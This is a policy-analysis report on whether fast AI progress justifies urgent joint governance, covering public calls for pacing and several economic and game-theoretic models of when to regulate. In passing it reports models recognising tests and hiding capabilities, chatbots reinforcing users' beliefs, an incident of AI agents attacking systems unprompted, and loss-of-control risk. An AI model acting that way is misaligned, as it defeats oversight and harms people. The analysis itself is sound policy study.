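# Does Rapid AI Progress Justify Urgent Collective Governance?

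## The argument for urgent action and the terms needed to judge it

Since 2023, AI researchers, company leaders, economists and United Nations officials have argued in growing numbers that artificial intelligence is improving so fast that governments and companies must soon act on it together. Many people on both sides of the debate would eventually accept some rules for a powerful technology. They disagree about whether to act before anyone knows in detail what the technology will do, and whether to act jointly, which is usually slower and harder to arrange than acting alone. This report examines how much the speed of progress adds to the case for urgent, joint action.

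A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Collective governance* means rules, standards or agreements that bind or coordinate several companies or several states. It includes treaties, national laws that apply to every large developer, and voluntary accords such as the one six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It does not include a single company's private safety policy. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping all development. A *pause* is a temporary stop to improving them.

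### Five premises

Advocates often make the case for urgency in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models will soon grow fast.
2. That growth will bring grave harms as well as benefits.
3. Protective rules take longer to build than the time available.
4. No company or state can solve the problem alone.
5. The collective action available now would do more good than harm.

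Someone can accept any four of these premises and still reject the conclusion. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That can still justify acting, since people insure their houses against far less likely events, but the case then depends heavily on the action's downsides.

One premise of the argument for urgent action is that AI capabilities are growing quickly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The trend could slow, or software tasks could be a poor guide to other kinds of work. The tests could also mislead, since the panel notes that models sometimes memorise published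 answers and that some may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Capability measurements are relevant to all these doubts, but less relevant to a stronger version of the premise, that progress will accelerate because AI systems are taking over the research that produces the next AI systems (*automated AI research*). Judging that version requires forecasts and studies of how much of the research AI can really do.

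Fast growth does not necessarily mean grave harm, and the kind of harm matters. Among the harms already on record, the panel lists AI-generated child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks that criminals carried out with AI assistance, and severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforced whatever their users believed. Other harms are still only possible, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems or putting dangerous biotechnology within reach of novices. A country can do a good deal about abuse material with its own criminal law. The case for international limits on development depends much more on the possible future harms, for which the evidence is thinner. The benefits of AI also matter. It has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people who go untreated, and a rule that held back such tools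 would also harm people. Controlled experiments and observation of AI in use are the places to look for evidence.

The premise about rules compares a rule's lead time, L, with the doubling time, D, of some measured capability. The *lead time* runs from the rule's first proposal to the date it takes effect, and the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that period. If L is two years, the panel's range for D gives a factor between about 11 (at seven months) and 64 (at four months). So a legislature drafting a rule for today's models could end up regulating very different ones, and it would not know how different. The factor applies to the length of software tasks, so an elevenfold increase does not imply that danger grows elevenfold.

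The premise can also fail because some protections need no lead time. For example, courts can already hold a company liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but argues that its incentives are not aligned well enough for it to be sufficient on its own. There are records of how long new rules have taken, both for older technologies and for AI since 2021.

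Some actors are much better placed than others to solve the problem alone. By the UN panel's figures for 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. The United States could therefore regulate most frontier AI development by binding its own developers, which Chile or Kenya could not do. The premise that no one can solve the problem alone looks strongest for competing companies and small states, and weaker for the United States, at least while its lead lasts. "Collective" governance may also involve rather few parties, since the panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Formal models of races between rivals and studies of when states have kept treaties help in judging the case for collective action.

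Even if all of this is true, urgent action could still be a mistake if the proposed action is bad. The UN panel itself acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether governance measures work. Dozens of governance instruments are already in use around the world, but their effects beyond paperwork are rarely measured. An advocate who shows that the danger is near and time is short has shown that good rules would be valuable, but not that anyone knows how to write them.

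### Four grades of action

"Act now" can mean very different things, and the evidence that would justify one of them may do nothing for another.

| Grade of action | Examples | What would make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tools and institutions to act later | Ways to check that parties keep an agreement; trained public evaluators | A fair chance of fast and dangerous growth; long lead times |
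| Transparency, testing and reporting rules | Published safety procedures; tests before release; incident reports | Risks that tests can detect; a body able to act on the results |
| Pacing | A waiting period before a new model may help to improve the next | Rivals who comply; a means of checking them; a good use for the time gained |
| A pause or ban | A stop to training beyond a set level of capability | Harms grave enough to outweigh the lost benefits; close to complete coverage |

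Measures further down the table require greater sacrifices, and a sensible government would generally want more evidence before adopting them. A one-in-ten chance of disaster might be ample reason to train evaluators and design inspection methods, because if the danger never comes, the main loss is some money and experts' time. Whether the same chance justifies a ban is much more debatable.

But the grades are not strictly ordered by how alarmed someone is. Someone who trusts tests to catch dangerous models has reason to support testing rules and to think a pause unnecessary. Evidence that tests are unreliable, for example because models can recognise them and hide what they can do, would weaken the case for testing rules and strengthen the case for a pause.

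Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, has moved through most of these grades in public. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that his company first backed measures that kept options open or helped the public see what was coming, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew the exact form the risks would take or how best to test for them. By mid-2026 he judged the risks plain enough for binding rules modeled on those for aviation. Qualified third parties would have to test models for the dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and the government could block a model's release. He advised against adopting anything stronger before the evidence supported it, but three months later he was asking for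 a slowdown.

### What the public calls have asked for

The first widely noticed proposal was among the most drastic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in the journal *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposed a more graduated response. It called for far more spending on safety research, and for government institutions able to enforce rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability.

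Several further calls for urgent action came close together in the summer of 2026. The UN panel's report, published on 1 July, is only partly such a call, though people often cite it as one. It provides evidence for some of the argument's premises, but the General Assembly set the panel up to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the urgent need its members describe is for independent assessment of AI systems. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists it may be too late to use it. They write that the window for coordinating global oversight "remains open". Dickinson, in *AI explained*, an article for the UN's own news service, wrote more sharply that the window may not stay open for long. The explicit call to act came from António Guterres, the Secretary-General, who had read the report. UN News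 (2026) reported that his message to governments at the launch was "do not wait", and in a press release from the United Nations (2026) he urged leaders to act together and without delay.

On 13 July a group of economists and AI researchers released a statement about AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the first signatories numbered more than 200, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that the number was approaching 2,000 and that signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. They hold that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did,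 in far less time. Statements with such broad support usually make modest requests, and this one asks only for preparation. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people, as quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It does not ask anyone to slow AI development. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, put the case more strongly in a separate comment, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

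In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published the same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools with which to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a request for the means to slow down, which they believe the world lacks, rather than for a slowdown itself.

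The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Their personal comments show that the wording left room for different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would spread awareness that coordination might become necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The list is good evidence that many well-informed people think the option is worth having, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it today.

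In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, so that safety work has time to keep up. Within two days, leaders of some of the other large AI companies had joined his call, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be checked. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

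Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, because its value depends on what people can do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or serious cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn how to control dangerous systems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, so people could use a year or two gained before models reach critical levels of capability to find out why they misbehave. He gives two reasons for changing his mind since the spring. AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

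Amodei's argument that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little is a good one for laboratory research, but it is weaker for institutions. Training inspectors, drafting treaties and developing verification methods all take a long time, and people could have begun without a dangerous model to study. Three years after the pause letter, *Pacing the Frontier* still said that the tools did not exist. One can therefore agree with Amodei about research and still think that 2023 was the year to start preparing for a slowdown. Outsiders have to take much of the acceleration since the summer on trust, because developers see far more of their own systems than anyone else does.

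Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for a US law. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days on its own, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap between the two periods is a rough indication of how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if a law also bound its rivals.

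Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before a point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each would then add up to 84 days. He wants companies to stop, even if they have to do it alone. The central disagreement is whether careful engineering can make the risk small. Amodei believes it can, and would stop if he no longer believed it. If he is wrong, pacing mostly postpones the harm.

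### The main objections

The opponents of urgent action do not share one position, and their objections land on different premises.

One argument against urgency is that adoption, the spread of a technology into actual use, sets the pace of its effects. The UN panel distinguishes what AI makes possible from what firms do with it. Firms' use of AI depends on skills, data and reorganised work, which all take time. If that is right, societies have longer to adapt than the growth in AI capabilities suggests. The argument is stronger for jobs and wages than for cyberattacks, which a few capable users can carry out.

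Another objection is that restraint hands the lead to rivals. Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI development, and Amodei cites the fear that authoritarian states will get there first as a reason against a pause. He does not think this fear rules out a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports, with approval, Amodei's view that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back. That answer depends on an estimate of the size of the lead, and the lead could change.

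A third objection is that company leaders have an interest in the rules they propose. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework from OpenAI and found that the company had specified preemption (federal law overriding state law) far more fully than the measurement methods on which the rest would depend. Interested parties can still be right, but their signatures are weaker evidence than measurements.

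Finally, rules written early can lock in mistakes. A commentary in Lawfare points out that the definitions of AI in many state and federal bills may not fit the models built a few years from now. Amodei concedes that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless compliance work and missed the most serious risks. A legislature that waits can write better-targeted rules, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and the delay may do more harm the faster capabilities grow.

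## Models of when to act under uncertainty

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can easily change its course, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge preferred technologies and policies that people can easily correct, so that mistakes come to light before they do much harm. He did not conclude that societies should always act early.

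The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls much the same problem an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the UN panel also uses. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives, which is less certain because, according to the report, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

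Governments have acted both too early and too late. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) gives an example of each: American stem-cell research fell behind after a moratorium in 2001, and governments still struggle to address the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Such cases cannot settle which mistake is more likely with AI, or which would do more harm. Formal models cannot settle this either, but they show which facts the answer depends on. The simplest models assume a single regulator with no rivals.

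### Option value

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to it, because it can support either acting now or waiting.

Keeping options open can mean either restraining AI development or waiting to regulate it, depending on whether the harm or the rule is harder to reverse and on how much people will learn in the meantime. The case for restraint is strongest when AI could do harm that nobody can undo. A developer can release a withheld model next year, but it cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them. Rules can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait before making them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes "ossification", in which the procedures for making rules become so burdensome that agencies cannot or will not update them. Chesterman's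 example of a law that reached too far is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would prevent a $200 billion loss if a certain danger is real. There is a 10% chance that it is, and waiting a year will reveal whether it is. Never acting costs $20 billion on average, twice the cost of the rule, so the rule is worth having if the only alternative is never to act.

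But the government can also wait a year and then decide. There is a 90% chance that the danger turns out to be unreal, in which case waiting has cost nothing. There is a 10% chance that it is real. Let q be the chance that a real danger strikes before the year is out. If it strikes, the loss is 200. If it does not, the government adopts the rule after all and pays 10. The average cost of waiting is therefore

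0.1 × [200q + 10(1 − q)] = 1 + 19q.

Acting now has the lower expected loss when 1 + 19q is more than 10, or when q is above about 47%. If the danger is very unlikely to strike within the year, waiting lowers the expected loss by almost 9, which is the option value. If the potential loss is 2,000 instead of 200, the expected loss from waiting is 1 + 199q and the threshold falls to about 4.5%. So when the potential loss is large enough, even a small chance that the danger strikes within the year is a reason to act before the facts are known.

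The example favors waiting in two ways. First, it assumes that the government will learn within the year whether the danger is real. If the government learned nothing, it would still want the rule at the end of the year, and waiting would cost 10 + 19q, which is never less than the cost of acting at once. Second, the example assumes that the whole cost of the rule is sunk on the first day. Suppose instead that only 2 of the 10 falls in the first year and the government can repeal the rule if the danger proves unreal. Acting now then costs 2.8 on average, and the threshold drops from 47% to about 9.5%, so making an early rule easy to repeal can matter as much as any new evidence about the danger.

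### What faster progress changes

Faster progress matters here mainly because it raises q. Suppose a danger becomes possible only after some measured capability has doubled twice more. If the capability doubles every 7 months, that takes 14 months, and a government that waits a year will learn the truth in time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a more recent estimate for software tasks, the danger becomes possible after about 7 months, and a disaster may happen before the government learns the truth.

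We can also express q as a *hazard*, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened yet. A q of 47% over a year corresponds to a steady hazard of a little over 5% a month, and a q of 4.5% to about 0.4% a month. Few people would put the present hazard of an AI catastrophe at 5% a month, but it is much less clear whether the hazard is, or soon will be, above 0.4%.

If a rule takes two years to build, starting now provides protection two years from now, and starting a year later provides it three years from now. Waiting a year therefore leaves the third year unprotected. The relevant q is the chance that the danger strikes in that year, when models will be much more capable than today's. Over the two-year lead time, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would grow about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months (2^(24/3.6)), or about 11-fold if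 it doubled every 7 months.

Harm need not grow in proportion to capability. It might stay near zero until AI models pass some threshold and then jump, or it might grow slowly because defenders use the same models as attackers or because adoption lags. Inferring danger from capability therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the formal models rest on quite different assumptions.

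Rapid AI progress can also weaken the case for a rule, because the benefits of AI may be growing fast too, which raises the cost of delaying them. In the example with a loss of 200, doubling the rule's cost to 20 would mean that acting now never beats waiting. With a loss of 2,000, the threshold would rise only from about 4.5% to about 9%. Fast progress therefore supports early action most strongly when the potential loss is very large compared with the rule's cost.

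### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that a technology that promises faster growth can deserve slower adoption.

In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which is called a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. People learn about the risk simply as time passes, because the longer no disaster occurs, the less likely one seems.

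The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. When damages are large and proportional to the new technology's productivity, a higher growth rate calls for slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, so being stuck with the technology is worse. Most of the gains from a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses only a small part of them.

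Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper includes a numerical example in which the old technology grows at 2% a year. There is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. These periods are long largely because learning about the risk is slow. Twenty years without a disaster would only lower its estimated chance from 20% to about 8%.

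The result shows that large benefits do not always justify haste, but it falls short of justifying urgent rules on frontier models. "Faster" here means about one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, not a capability that doubles every few months. The mathematics also breaks down if the new technology's growth rate reaches the rate at which people discount the future, 4% in the example. The effect can reverse in the early years, when faster growth soon makes the new technology much better than the old. It also assumes that damages rise in step with productivity, which is plausible for AI-written disinformation or cyberattacks. A more robust finding is that unregulated firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

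Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gets a very different answer by changing one assumption. He supposes that people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share adopted, so a regulator who adopts no AI learns nothing about its harms by waiting.

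For example, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 4 in each period if AI turns out to be harmful, and that the two periods count equally. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25%. But if regulators can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, they risk the damage for only one period. Full adoption is then worth 1 − 4μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, so the total is positive whenever μ is below 40%.

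| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | About two thirds |
| 28% | None | Full | About 43% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, optimists should hold back a little to avoid committing fully before they know the harms, while moderate pessimists should adopt a little to learn about them. Gans contrasts this learning through adoption with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harms whether or not anyone uses the product. Lab learning removes the reason to adopt early, and it is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

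The kind of learning AI allows depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratories are poor at predicting how people will adapt. A chatbot may make school assessment harder in its first year and give pupils a personal tutor in its fifth, and no test before release would show whether the benefit outweighs the harm. His argument is convincing for harms of that kind, which come gradually and leave time to respond. It does not work for a catastrophe, because nobody can withdraw the technology afterwards and do better in the second period. Gans is fairly open about this limit, and he is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity.

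He also treats the 2023 pause letter as a call to pause adoption, but the letter asked laboratories to stop training stronger models. During such a pause, people would have kept using the existing models and learning from them. People can therefore still learn quickly from use while development is limited, as long as the lessons from today's models apply to later ones.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

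In practice people learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time, and a company usually knows more than its regulator about what its own models can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what rule a regulator should write when it knows less than the company. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, step by step, and can never scale it back down. It learns in both ways as it goes. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

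Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may have scaled by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may go slower but not faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind that it might have. The intuition is that a company keener on risk than society will stay below the cap only when it has good reason to be careful, and any such reason would also justify caution for society. The regulator can therefore leave such restraint to the company and concentrate on stopping excess. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with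 this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon, which matters for a government that cannot bind its successors.

*Technology Speed Limits* extends their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which dealt only with learning by use. They linked that paper to regulatory sandboxes, schemes that let firms try out a new technology under supervision. The theorems describe the shape of a good rule but don't give a number for the limit, and a regulator has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful before it can work out its own preferred path. The result is still relevant to the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in his second essay on pacing. A waiting period fixed in a statute is a speed limit, but it is adaptive only if somebody has the power to lengthen or shorten it when the evidence changes.

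### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Supporters of pacing tend to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay will be short enough to keep the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep both promises. He finds that it depends on how much a month of safety research improves safety, which nobody has measured.

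Gan models one AI laboratory from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe means permanently losing control of AI. Part of the risk comes from operating a dangerous model and accumulates each month. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, and slowing down does not reduce it. Safety knowledge lowers both parts of the risk for the current model and all later ones.

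The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three leading companies.

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling just from being in operation. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
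2. If safety research is as productive as the scenario implies, and all compute goes into it, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The time available is 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2 divided by 30), no policy of any kind could keep both promises.
4. One policy that can work is to learn first. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, and then it follows the original development path a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, it has four times as much after the year's wait. The research that would have taken half of its compute now takes an eighth, and the rest can go on producing safety knowledge.
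5. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario implies. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results leave the question open.

At the 0.69 level, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and the loss is heaviest at the start because they get nothing until month 30. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as the scenario implies, a gentler version with 7.5 months of learning would also leave a risk of about 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value of five-year services. Evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable to customers.

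Gan acknowledges that all of these figures rest on judgments taken from one scenario. The productivity figure is the least reliable, because it is derived from a guess about an outcome and has no experimental support. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to reach 40%, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

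Some of the conclusions depend more on the inputs than others. If the full-speed risk were 10% rather than 75%, the hazard and the matching ceiling would shrink together, and the 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same. But the policy would cut the risk from 10% to about 0.6%, and people might reasonably object to going two and a half years without service for that reduction. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the policy would reduce five-year services by 43%.

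Gan's analysis also supports two warnings for advocates of pacing that do not depend much on the exact numbers. First, a monthly ceiling is less strict than it sounds. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, and the policy above does much better only because it stays well below the ceiling most of the time. Second, slowing down is not safe in itself, because if safety research achieves nothing, a slower path only adds months with dangerous models in operation.

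If safety research is useless in the scenario, a rule that reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes laboratories do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of the second kind, but with a much shorter delay. Its value depends on whether current models have made safety research much more productive, as he claims.

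The timing of the extra time also matters. Early in the period the models have little power to do harm, so waiting a month adds almost no risk, and what researchers learn in that month helps protect every later model. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when a pause with ordinary levels of safety research would add more risk than it removed. Gan finds one important exception to pausing early. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn on early models no longer applies by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. Amodei's remark about learning human psychology from bacteria is an argument that both conditions hold.

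### What delay costs people now alive

Gan measures the harm from delay in lost services. Delay could also mean that many people die of conditions advanced AI would have cured. *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, models how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value fast, a rich society has little to gain from growth and should accept hardly any risk. But if AI also reduces mortality, the tolerable risk rises a great deal, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra goods do.

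Bostrom takes this line of thought much further, comparing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He supposes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

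That figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Few serious proposals would give up the technology for ever, so it is more useful to ask when a year's delay is worthwhile. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. On Bostrom's premises, waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its present value. If the risk of disaster is now 20%, a year of safety work has to bring it below about 18%. In his fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily, because rapid safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

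The high break-even risk in the simple comparison depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Risk aversion has a smaller effect. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but even if the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the break-even risk would still be about 83%.

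A deeper objection is that the calculation counts only people alive today. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk, and that it would matter to an overall judgment. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and someone who gives those generations even modest weight will accept much less risk in exchange for speed. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs a risky launch against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he notes selfish actors would gamble more. Binder's few percent is far below Bostrom's 97% largely because they count different people's lives. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper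 as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the decisive system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. So in many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before deploying it widely. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Even his case for speed therefore depends on someone having the authority to delay deployment, tests good enough to show when deployment is safe, and a way to keep competitors from deploying their own systems during the pause.

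## Models of racing and agreement between rivals

A developer that slows down loses only time if it has no rivals, but if it has rivals it may also lose its lead, and it loses more of that lead the faster the field moves. Suppose one company pauses for six months while the others carry on. The others' capability grows relative to the paused company's by a factor of about 1.8 if capability doubles every 7 months, and by about 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. So rapid progress can make a company or country less willing to slow down alone, even as it makes the danger of not slowing down more pressing. This is the main reason to think that rapid progress calls for joint action as well as early action. Whether rivals can agree depends on what each wants and what each can find out about the others.

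### Two rivals, four outcomes

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example of two countries that can each pause or race. Each values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. A country that races alone gets all the control; otherwise they split it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In the table, country A's payoff comes first.

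| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.0.

Now suppose A comes to believe that even one country racing alone carries a 40% risk. Racing alone is then worth only 2.2 to A, and A would rather pause if B pauses too. But B hasn't changed its mind and still races, so A races too, because it would get 1.0 by racing and only 0.4 by waiting. A's new belief still makes an agreement easier, because only B now needs deterring. If B came to share A's view, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side is happy to pause if it trusts the other to pause.

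*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how high the risk of disaster must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. It is worth zero if nobody builds superintelligence, winning is worth W, and a disaster is a loss of D. Under these assumptions, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view of the United States and China, calling their situation a "trust dilemma". They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

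These arguments are persuasive to governments that share their premises, but each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. A government that estimates the risk at 0.1% may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may also value winning very highly, which raises the threshold. Even in a stag hunt, joint racing is a stable outcome, because a side that expects the other to race will race too.

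### Cutting corners to win

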